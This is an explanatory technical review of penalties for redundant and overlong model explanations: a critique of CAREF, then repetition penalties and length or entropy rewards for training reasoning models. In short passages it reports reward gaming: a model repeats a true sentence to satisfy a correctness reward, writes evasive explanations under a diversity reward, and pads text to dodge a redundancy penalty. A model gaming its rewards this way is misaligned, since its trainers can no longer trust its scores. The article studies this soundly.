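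Nithisopa and Panboonyuen write that CAREF improves nBERT on all the datasets, but nBERT fell on ECQA in their own results. It fell further when they updated every parameter instead of only the queries. Accuracy on ECQA dropped from 89.41% to 86.29% and nBERT from 80.16 to 77.51, while mean nBERT rose only from 79.24 to 79.47.

The last column is more favourable to the method. Among correct answers, the explanations came 0.7 to 1.3 points closer to the human-written ones on every dataset, including ECQA. So higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain in nBERT, and the fall on ECQA comes entirely from additional wrong answers. BERTScore differed little between models of very different quality, so a gain of one point could be a real improvement in how the explanations read.

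However, another fine-tuning method reached the same level without the penalties. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added alongside them. The smallest version in these experiments trained only 0.58% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and reached a mean accuracy of 88.92% and a mean nBERT of 80.91. Here is how it compares with CAREF-AQ on each dataset:

| Dataset | nBERT, CAREF-AQ | nBERT, small LoRA | nBERT ÷ accuracy, CAREF-AQ | nBERT ÷ accuracy, small LoRA |
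|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 74.42 | 74.50 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| ECQA | 80.31 | 82.94 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| ComVE | 87.29 | 87.78 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| e-SNLI | 81.97 | 78.43 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Among correct answers, the explanations score almost the same on this measure. LoRA has a higher nBERT on three of the four datasets. CAREF-AQ's average lead of 0.09 depends entirely on e-SNLI, where CAREF-AQ answered 88.48% of the questions correctly and LoRA answered 84.69%. The penalties may only have corrected a weakness of query-only fine-tuning that LoRA doesn't have. Adding them to LoRA would test this, but the published comparisons don't include that combination.

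The comparison with AdaLoRA, a variant that decides during training where to put its added parameters, is less useful. Its mean accuracy was 23.59%, and on e-SNLI it scored 0.56%, although random guessing would give about 33%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model wasn't producing valid answers, whereas Nithisopa and Panboonyuen take the results as evidence that updating few parameters doesn't guarantee robust explanations. Solano and colleagues saw a similar collapse with AdaLoRA at almost the same size, which scored 0.18% on the offensive posts, while a smaller version scored 61.80%, so the choice of settings is a likely cause.

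Tuning may also have raised CAREF's score slightly. If Nithisopa and Panboonyuen searched for the best $\alpha$ and $\lambda_{\text{SCED}}$ on the same 350 examples that produce the final score, that score would be a little too high. FEB's designers avoid this by fixing a model's settings in advance, following published advice on few-shot evaluation. The baselines without SCED have neither setting to tune.

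### What does "without rationale supervision" mean?

According to its full title, CAREF works "without rationale supervision". This is true of the SCED term, which uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to mark the important words in each input. Nithisopa and Panboonyuen go further, saying that their objective needs no outside signal except task labels.

That is hard to reconcile with the FEB protocol, in which the 48 training examples contain human-written explanations. If CAREF's training text included these explanations, the next-token loss trained the model to reproduce them word by word, which is direct supervision. If the text had only the answers, 50 passes through it would probably have trained the model to stop after the answer, and its nBERT score would have been close to zero. The high nBERT scores therefore suggest that the model trained on explanations.

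Flan-T5 had also been trained on explanations before these experiments began. It is a version of T5 that Google researchers trained further on more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions, some of them with chains of thought. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) lists the nine datasets that supplied Flan-T5's explanations, including ECQA, e-SNLI and SenseMaking, another name for ComVE. Flan-T5's training therefore included explanations for three of CAREF's four datasets, and it may even have included some of the evaluation questions.

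This would help explain the high starting scores. On ECQA, Solano and colleagues' T5 model reached 55.5% accuracy with query-only updates, and GPT-3 reached 60.6% in Marasović and colleagues' tests. Flan-T5 reached 90.28% before anyone added a penalty. Flan-T5 is also generally easier to fine-tune than T5. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *The Flan Collection* that it learned single tasks faster and ended up more accurate.

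Comparing training with and without the penalties is still fair, because both start from the same model. But the comparison only shows how the penalties affect a model that can already explain these tasks. A model learning to explain from 48 examples alone would start with much less certain word predictions, and SCED pushes uncertain predictions in the opposite direction from confident ones.

### Are the explanations more concise?

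The evidence that CAREF makes explanations more concise consists of selected examples. Nithisopa and Panboonyuen describe one CAREF explanation from CoS-E as more concise and factually precise than the baseline's. They call the baseline's explanations "redundant" for ECQA and "verbose paraphrases" for e-SNLI. They don't report average lengths or count repetitions.

Solano and colleagues' raters, by contrast, recorded repetition of the input as a separate fault, which gives a count of one kind of redundancy. In one CAREF example, the method correctly chooses a garage as a good place to store a ladder, while the baseline chooses the backyard. Because the baseline's answer is wrong, this example can't show which method writes better explanations for the same answer.

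The formula gives little reason to expect shorter text. Like an entropy penalty, SCED can affect length only indirectly. A model can also satisfy it by copying from the question, because a model that is copying usually assigns high probability to the next word.

### What the human ratings measure

Nithisopa and Panboonyuen also asked NLP researchers to rate 30 explanations of correct answers for each dataset. The raters saw the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and decided whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 0.67, "weak no" as 0.33 and "no" as 0.

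Two earlier studies used the same question and almost the same scale. The table puts all the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Flan-T5 with CAREF | T5, full fine-tuning (Solano and colleagues) | GPT-3 (Marasović and colleagues) | Human-written (Marasović and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 69 | 42 | 45 | 71 |
| e-SNLI | 58 | 30 | 42 | 77 |
| ComVE | 53 | 22 | 42 | 77 |
| CoS-E | 47 | – | – | – |

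CAREF's explanations scored higher than the other models', and on ECQA they nearly matched the human-written ones. But Marasović and colleagues used crowd workers, and one of the two raters for the T5 model was an author of that study, so the raters may explain part of the difference. Flan-T5's earlier training on explanations may explain much of the rest.

Nithisopa and Panboonyuen don't give ratings for Flan-T5 without the penalties, which would have settled whether CAREF made the difference. They report that CAREF produced more "strong yes" labels, including 44 on ECQA, but give no figure for the baseline. The 44 labels must come from several raters, since there were only 30 explanations.

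Even a fair comparison of these ratings would measure only plausibility. Nithisopa and Panboonyuen designed the scale to separate plausible explanations from faithful ones, and a "yes" means that the explanation "clearly and causally justifies the answer". But Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here too, because the raters could judge whether the stated reason supports the answer but not whether the model used it.

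Suppose the model chose "garage" for the ladder only because "garage" often appears near "store" in its training text. Its explanation might be that garages have room for tall objects. Raters would probably accept this, and BERTScore would be high if a person had written a similar explanation, but it would still give the wrong reason for the model's choice. An explanation that cited the word association would be faithful but would score badly with raters and BERTScore.

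The same problem occurs with wrong answers. nBERT scores a faithful explanation of a mistake as zero, even though such an explanation is particularly useful to someone trying to correct the model.

Nithisopa and Panboonyuen acknowledge that measures based on BERTScore don't fully capture causal faithfulness or logical consistency. Their only other evidence comes from the raters, so their claim of improved faithfulness has no direct support. Solano and colleagues are more cautious about the same kind of results, warning that a model may have relied on a spurious correlation or a protected attribute such as race even when its explanation is reasonable.

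Human-written explanations can't be the standard for faithfulness, because their writers were explaining the correct answer and not the model's behaviour. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that nobody has truly faithful explanations to compare against, so it checks whether a model's explanations are consistent with its behaviour. In the ladder example, that could mean removing the words the explanation relies on and checking whether the answer changes. CAREF's experiments don't include such a test.

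## Which penalties remove repetition rather than length?

None of the penalties described so far depends on whether an explanation repeats itself. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a small language model, asked whether a snow leopard can swim, wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." Half of this explanation is redundant, but a length penalty would hardly affect it because it has only twelve words. The same penalty would be far larger for a proof with fifty different steps, even if none of them were redundant. To remove repetition, a penalty has to depend on what came earlier in the text.

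### How models get stuck in loops

Once a language model has repeated a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) by feeding a model many copies of the same sentence and recording the probability of each word. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. Further copies raised it almost steadily until it levelled off. Sentences that were probable to begin with reached a high probability after only a few copies. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports the effect in speech models too. The more times researchers inserted the word "purple" into a conversation, the more often the models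 said it over the next 20 seconds.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, have the same problem. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave several of them competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. When the models always picked the most likely token, one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model that had supplied its training examples looped in only 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

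Pipis and colleagues attribute this to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the training examples continue with the right next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. The restatement keeps its 0.3 and becomes the most likely option. If the program picks it, the same options come up again.

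An entropy penalty would make this worse. The penalty raises an option's probability only if it is already above $\exp(-H)$, about 0.18 here (see the derivative in the section on entropy), so it would make the restatement more likely and all five ways forward less likely. Pipis and colleagues didn't test an entropy penalty, but they varied the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's word probabilities without retraining it. Every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures, where the probabilities are sharpest, and looped less as the temperature rose.

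### Unlikelihood training

The best-known early remedy is unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. The ordinary loss for a correct token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$. To discourage a token, we can treat its absence as the correct outcome. That outcome has probability $1-p$, so the loss is $-\log(1-p)$. Adding this for every unwanted token gives

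$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the correct next token, $C_t$ is the set of tokens already used, leaving out $x_t$ itself, and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted repeat costs 2.30 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and only 0.11 at 0.1. The cost is therefore highest for the confident repeats that keep a loop going.

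Suppose a training explanation begins "The reviewer hated the film because" and continues with "the". The penalty applies to any probability the model gives to "reviewer", "hated", "film" or "because", but not to "the", which is the correct next word.

This version only trains the model on human-written text, which rarely loops. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a version in which the model writes its own continuation and is penalized for every token that belongs to a repeated phrase. They tested both on Wikipedia articles, with the model always picking the most likely next word. Lower perplexity is better.

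| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on used words | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Penalty on repeated phrases | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human-written text | 0.6% | – |

In a separate comparison, crowd workers preferred the text from the model with both penalties to the ordinary model's text 82% of the time.

However, when Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that this model's text usually had little to do with the passage it was meant to continue. The formula suggests why. Lowering one word's probability spreads the lost probability over all the other words in proportion to what they already had, whether or not they fit. The model's own continuations contain no correct next word to offset this. Feeding the model repeated sentences also still raised the probability of another copy, so the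 tendency to loop remained.

Xu and colleagues' alternative, DITTO, trains the model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence many times, and teaches it to make each copy about half as probable as the one before. DITTO left more repetition than unlikelihood training (22.0% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 7.6%), but people preferred its text in 65% of comparisons.

The main models in these two studies had about 750 million parameters or fewer. Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but according to Pipis and colleagues, severe looping returned with reasoning models, whose training examples include a lot of backtracking and reflection.

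### Measuring redundancy

The simplest measure is the one in the table above, the share of word sequences that have already appeared. For sequences of $n$ words, it is

$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different sequences}}{\text{total number of sequences}}.$$

The snow leopard explanation has ten three-word sequences, six of them distinct, so it scores 0.4. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026), which describes a forensic system for images and text, uses this ratio directly as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The measure misses paraphrase. "The snow leopard is a cat. It belongs to the cat family" is just as long and hardly more informative, but it scores zero.

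Comparing the meanings of sentences can catch paraphrases. A neural network turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program calculates how close two embeddings are. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), the training program finds the most similar earlier sentence and applies a penalty if the similarity is above a threshold. The penalty grows with each further repeat. This could also penalize useful steps that look alike. "So x is at least 3" and "So x is at most 3" differ by one word, but both are needed to show that x is 3.

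A more direct test is to remove some of the text and see whether the answer changes. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short and made the model answer immediately. A ten-step chain is 80% redundant if the model can already answer correctly after two steps. Across 1,880 correct chains from four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the model could answer correctly after just the first step in at least half of the chains.

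These figures probably overstate the waste. A model that could have solved a problem without writing anything will pass the test after one step, whatever that step contains. When GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four models studied, read the same partial chains, redundancy was only 31% to 60%. On the harder problems, the figure for Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell from 90.9% to 31.0%. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures whether the model still needs a piece of text, not whether writing it was pointless.

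Removing steps one at a time also works poorly when a chain contains the same essential fact twice. Deleting either copy leaves the answer unchanged, so both copies seem redundant, but deleting both could make the answer wrong.

### A diversity reward for explanations

Ramnath and colleagues applied a repetition measure to free-text explanations. Their method, MaRio, trains a T5 model with 0.7 billion parameters to write an explanation and then an answer. The model first learns from explanations written by GPT-3. It then writes its own, and the program scores them for plausibility, support for the correct answer, correctness of the model's answer and diversity. The diversity score is

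$$\text{diversity} = \prod_{n=2}^{4} (1 - \text{rep}_n),$$

which is 0.22 for the snow leopard explanation and 1 for its paraphrased version. The program sorts the explanations into bands by score and puts a code for each band in front of the text. The model learns which kind of explanation follows each code, and at test time it receives the codes for the best bands.

The table compares MaRio with ordinary fine-tuning on five question-answering datasets, using the better of MaRio's two variants for each dataset. The last column shows how often at least two of the three annotators preferred only MaRio's explanation.

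| Dataset | Diversity | Accuracy | Preferred MaRio |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.95 → 0.97 | 57.6% → 65.1% | 83% |
| QuaRel | 0.95 → 0.97 | 77.0% → 79.9% | 75% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.98 → 0.99 | 63.7% → 66.1% | 71% |
| NumerSense | 1.00 → 1.00 | 46.2% → 55.3% | 67% |
| QASC | 0.96 → 0.99 | 58.6% → 60.2% | 67% |

The diversity reward can't explain much of this improvement, because there was little repetition to remove. On NumerSense there was almost none, but accuracy still rose by nine points and people still preferred MaRio's explanations. The other rewards probably caused most of the gains.

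The diversity reward may be more useful for stopping a model from exploiting the other rewards. The snow leopard explanation came from an experiment in which Ramnath and colleagues rewarded only factual correctness, as judged by another language model. Repeating a true statement was an easy way to score well. When they added a reward for diversity, the model wrote incomplete explanations. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it gave a short, true definition of hypothermia with no repetition, but it didn't mention Venus or answer the question.

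### Redundancy before and after the answer

The researchers behind *Reconsidering Overthinking* penalize external redundancy, the text after the first correct answer, separately from internal redundancy, which is text before that point that makes little progress. To measure internal redundancy, they divide the text up to the first correct answer into overlapping windows of several sentences and average the similarity between neighbouring windows. The reward for a correct answer is

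$$R = (1 - E)\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(S - 0.7)}}\right),$$

where $E$ is the share of tokens after the first correct answer and $S$ is the average similarity. A wrong final answer earns nothing. The second factor is 0.98 when the similarity is 0.5, 0.50 when it is 0.7 and 0.12 when it is 0.8. Moderate similarity therefore costs almost nothing, which matters because neighbouring steps in a coherent argument have a lot in common. A chain with a similarity of 0.6 and 40% of its tokens after the answer would earn 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.53.

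This table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with two methods that target length for comparison.

| Training | Tokens | Similarity | Share after answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,549 | 0.78 | 55% | 82.2% |
| Limit on length | 2,101 | 0.73 | 40% | 83.7% |
| Reward for shorter correct responses | 1,543 | 0.66 | 15% | 82.8% |
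| Both redundancy penalties | 1,505 | 0.51 | 8% | 83.8% |

The redundancy penalties gave the lowest similarity and the least text after the answer, as expected, since the reward contains both measures. But rewarding shorter correct responses shortened the chains almost as much and removed most of the text after the answer. On harder problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the redundancy penalties cut the average chain from 8,681 to 6,077 tokens and raised accuracy from 28.5% to 34.0%. However, similarity, which the internal penalty is meant to reduce, rose slightly from 0.71 to 0.73.

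With only the external penalty, the chains got shorter at first and then longer again. The penalty depends on the share of text after the answer, and a model can also reduce that share by writing more before the answer. Adding the internal penalty prevented this.

The two kinds of redundancy differed most in how removing them affected accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers first applied the external penalty until only 9% of the text came after the answer, and accuracy hardly changed. They then added the internal penalty, and accuracy fell as similarity fell, most sharply on AIME. They think the model had begun to skip steps it needed. The same pattern appeared in a second model.

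However, text after the answer is redundant only in hindsight. A model generates it without confirmation that its first answer is correct, and the same double-check could catch a mistake on another problem. The reward partly allows for this, because text that corrects a wrong answer comes before the first correct one, where the external penalty doesn't apply. The method also needs a recognizable answer. The researchers trained only on problems with numerical answers of at least two digits, and they acknowledge that an open-ended explanation may have no sentence that marks where the useful part ends.

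### Penalties on individual steps

Several methods try to find redundant steps anywhere in a chain of thought. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores a chain by the share of its steps that review earlier work, plus its length relative to other chains for the same question. Training then favours correct chains with low scores, so a check that found a real mistake is penalised as much as a pointless one. *ATTNPO* (2026) treats a step as redundant if it receives less attention than average from the final solution. *ThoughtFold* (2026) removes steps, checks that the model still reaches the right answer, and trains the model to favour the shorter chain.

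Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how much each step raises the log-probability of the correct answer. They divide the chain into steps of about 350 tokens. If a chain is longer than the median correct chain for the same problem, it receives a total penalty $P$ proportional to the excess, and step $k$ gets the share

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-g_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}},$$

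where $g_k$ is the step's gain and $\tau$ controls how strongly the shares differ. With $\tau = 1$ and three steps that gain 1, 0 and 0, the useful step gets 16% of the penalty and the others get 42% each.

On six benchmarks, this method reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens and raised its accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5%. Spreading the same kind of penalty evenly over the steps gave 5,499 tokens and 46.3%. Targeting the less useful steps used about a fifth fewer tokens than the even penalty and barely changed accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain came from the other rewards, since the model reached 45.7% with them and no length penalty.

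Rewards for individual steps can also cause repetition. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its training program subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a chain repeats itself without reaching the exact answer.

### Was the removed step really redundant?

Li and colleagues tested their measure by deleting a step from a correct chain and having the model rewrite the rest. Deleting a step with a high gain lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for one with a low gain. This supports the measure, but the model could have restored the missing content while rewriting, so the test may underestimate how much a step matters.

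Another of their tests suggests that steps with low gains can still be useful on hard problems. Including such a step raised the model's chance of reaching the right answer by 14 points when that chance was below 25%, but added nothing when it was between 50% and 75%. A step can apparently help the model find a solution later without immediately making the answer more probable. Penalizing such steps on easy problems is fairly safe, but the same training may also remove them on hard ones.

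Repeating a failed attempt is a better target for a penalty. Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to search for a goal at the end of one of five paths. When the network always took its most likely move, it kept returning to the same wrong paths and reached the goal only 44% of the time. Training it on examples that favoured unexplored paths raised its success rate to 100%. But this network only had to choose a path it hadn't tried. If a model loops because it can't find the next step of a proof, a repetition penalty can stop the loop without helping it find that step.

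Readers may need restatements that the model doesn't. *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue* (2022) found that when people repeat a phrase in conversation, what they say becomes more predictable, which may make it easier to follow. In a long explanation, repeating an earlier result can also save the reader from looking back for it. The chain-of-thought penalties in this section score a step by its wording, its position or its usefulness to a model, so training can remove helpful reminders along with padding.

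## How are reasoning models trained to write shorter chains of thought?

Penalties on redundancy need some way to recognize redundant text. Counting tokens is simpler, and many developers of reasoning models penalize only the token count during reinforcement learning.

### Comparing answers within a group

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to the same problem, usually between 5 and 16. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and then calculates the answer's advantage:

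$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation. Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If one answer out of four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each.

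If all the answers to a problem are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A length penalty changes this by giving correct answers of different lengths different rewards. Because these differences are divided by their standard deviation, multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the advantages the same. On easy problems, then, even a tiny penalty weight pushes the model towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one. The weight matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

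### Three ways to charge for length

The most direct penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward for each token, so a correct answer scores 1 − λ × length and a wrong one scores −λ × length. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that a large λ can make a model collapse into short, incorrect answers. With λ at 0.001, for example, a wrong answer of ten tokens scores −0.01, which is higher than the −1 for a correct answer of 2,000 tokens.

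Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, use a hard limit. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain the correct final answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a fixed token limit $L$, a short wrong answer earns nothing, and there is no penalty weight to choose. A correct answer just under the limit scores as well as one far below it. Choosing $L$ is difficult because if it is much shorter than the model's usual answers, few of them score and the model has little to learn from. Hou and colleagues therefore also lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, they considered only versions that had lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on a validation set, and kept the one with the shortest answers.

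Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 2000 tokens", and vary it from problem to problem during training. Their first reward, L1-Exact, penalizes any distance from the target:

$$r = c - \alpha\,|n^* - n|,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n^*$ is the target, $n$ is the actual length and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. The second, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

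$$r = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

where "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The table shows the rewards for correct answers when the target is 2,000 tokens, using the same $\alpha$ for both.

| Length of correct answer | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
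| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0 |

L1-Exact controls length without favouring brevity. If the target is 2,000 tokens and a problem needs only 300, this reward trains the model to write another 1,700. L1-Max favours shorter answers, and its reward is multiplied by $c$, which is 0 for a wrong answer, so a wrong answer gets no reward at any length.

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a released model trained with L1-Exact for about 300 steps and then with L1-Max for about 100, using target lengths between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

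The third design compares each answer with the others in its group. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, used it to train the reasoning model of that name. For a correct answer of length $n_i$, the length reward is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Three correct answers of 200, 400 and 600 tokens receive +0.5, 0 and −0.5, which the program multiplies by a weight and adds to the reward for correctness. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short.

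This reward depends on how an answer's length compares with the others in its group, so it adapts to the problem. This is useful because 4,000 tokens may be short for a hard proof but long for a sum. However, the reward ignores the size of the differences. Answers of 400, 401 and 402 tokens would receive +0.5, 0 and −0.5, just as they would if the gaps were much larger. And since each group always has a shortest answer, the reward keeps favoring shorter answers however short they become, and only the reward for correctness can stop them from shrinking further.

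*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) compares this with a similar method by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, which rewards brevity only among correct answers and preserves accuracy better. A wrong answer may have needed more reasoning, so shortening it could be counterproductive. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also avoids subtracting a fixed penalty and rescales the reward instead.

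### How much shorter, and at what cost?

Hou and colleagues trained three models on 2,470 competition problems and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the averages before and after lowering the limit in stages to 2,000 tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
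| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |

The first model had learned only by imitating a larger model's answers, so the small gain in the first row probably comes from reinforcement learning itself. DeepScaleR is the same model after reinforcement learning for accuracy. The other two rows therefore better show how much the limit reduces accuracy. QwQ-32B lost most on the hardest benchmark, AIME 2024, where its accuracy fell from 78.8% to 72.5%. During its training, accuracy held up until the chains became shorter than a certain length, then dropped sharply.

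Lowering the token limit in stages helped DeepScaleR, which reached only 61.7% when trained with the 2,000-token limit from the start. Lowering it in stages made no real difference to QwQ-32B.

Once the limit was lifted, the trained models often exceeded it. The first model averaged 1,938 tokens on MATH-500 but 5,631 on AIME 2024. It had apparently learned to write more concisely, but it still wrote more for harder problems. This is an advantage over cutting off an untrained model at a set length. In one example with a 2,000-token budget, the original model used 453 tokens to understand the problem and ran out before it found its mistake. The trained model used 166 tokens for the same step and solved the problem.

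Hou and colleagues also counted phrases to see what the shorter chains left out. Per thousand tokens, phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, those that signal checking became slightly rarer, and those that signal calculation became slightly more common. To test whether the shorter chains were still readable, they measured the text's predictability to another language model, which barely changed (for the first model, perplexity was 1.90, compared with 1.91). This rules out gibberish but doesn't measure whether a person could follow the argument.

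Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1-Exact from DeepScaleR to write answers of a target length. On mathematics problems, its average length was within about 3% of the target, but answers that were too long offset answers that were too short. The root-mean-square error was 18%, which further training reduced to 10%. The error in average length rose to 21% on other reasoning tasks and 41% on general-knowledge questions, mostly because the model fell short of long targets on questions that needed little reasoning.

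L1-Exact was about one percentage point less accurate than a version of DeepScaleR trained with the same 4,000-token maximum but no length target. L1-Max matched that version, often with far fewer tokens than L1-Exact. L1-Max averaged 47.8% on four mathematics benchmarks with 816 tokens, while GPT-4o, a much larger model that doesn't write long chains of thought, scored 45.6% with 840 tokens.

### Do length penalties remove the wrong tokens?

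A length penalty lowers the reward of a whole answer. Suppose the 600-token answer in the earlier example solves the problem in its first 200 tokens and uses the rest for checking. If the group contains only the three correct answers, GRPO gives this answer an advantage of −1.22, which applies equally to the solution and the checking. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this credit confounding in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*.

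The objection is stronger for a single group than for training as a whole. If the same solution step appears in all three answers, training lowers its probability in the long answer and raises it in the short one, and the two changes roughly cancel. Training will keep a step that appears mainly in long answers if it raises the chance of a correct result by enough to outweigh the penalty for its length. A uniform penalty can therefore separate useful from useless steps, given enough samples. With eight or sixteen answers per problem, though, the separation is noisy, for the same reason that useful words in a rationale are penalized when a random mask selects them along with useless ones.

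Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tried to locate useless tokens by their entropy. In chains from a 7-billion-parameter model, entropy was often high at words such as "maybe", "wait" and "check". They divided each chain at such points, removed the end and had the model answer from the rest. Removing the last segment cut reasoning tokens by 26.8% and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four cut tokens by 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, so much of the late text, but not all of it, was redundant.

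Three recent methods base what they discourage on entropy. They differ in whether they use its average, its trend or its position in the chain.

### Rewarding low average entropy

Cumulative Entropy Regulation, from Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, adds a bonus for correct answers with low average entropy. Their reward simplifies to

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\bar{H}} & \text{if correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if wrong,} \end{cases}$$

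where $\bar{H}$ is the mean entropy over all the tokens in the answer. Since $e^{\bar{H}}$ is an effective number of options, a correct answer with about 1.5 options per token earns 1.33 and one with about 1.2 earns 1.42. The gap is small, but in a group of correct answers GRPO scales it up, just as it does with length.

The idea came from plotting the running average of entropy over the course of an answer. In models that answer briefly, this average rose at the start and then levelled off or fell. In Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched on, it kept rising, even after the correct answer had appeared. Bin and colleagues interpret the continued rise as unnecessary exploration, and they want the model to explore first and then settle on an answer. However, the reward uses only the final average, so a chain that settles down can score the same as one that is moderately uncertain throughout.

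Two models trained for five passes through the training data of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. These results are for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,349 → 391 | 92.8% → 94.1% |
| MATH-500 | 4,459 → 2,709 | 65.2% → 64.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 11,344 → 9,216 | 64.4% → 61.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 12,120 → 9,566 | 48.9% → 51.1% |

The AIME differences are too small to interpret. A fall from 64.4% to 61.1% is a drop from 58 correct answers out of 90 to 55. The pattern reversed for the larger Qwen3-8B, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.6% while its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 63.3% to 65.6%.

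The 71% cut on GSM8K looks less impressive next to a version that Bin and colleagues trained with the reward for accuracy alone.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,349 | 92.8% | 11,344 | 64.4% |
| Accuracy only | 887 | 95.2% | 10,954 | 64.4% |
| Accuracy and entropy | 391 | 94.1% | 9,216 | 61.1% |
| Entropy bonus for wrong answers too | 543 | 91.9% | 8,750 | 62.2% |

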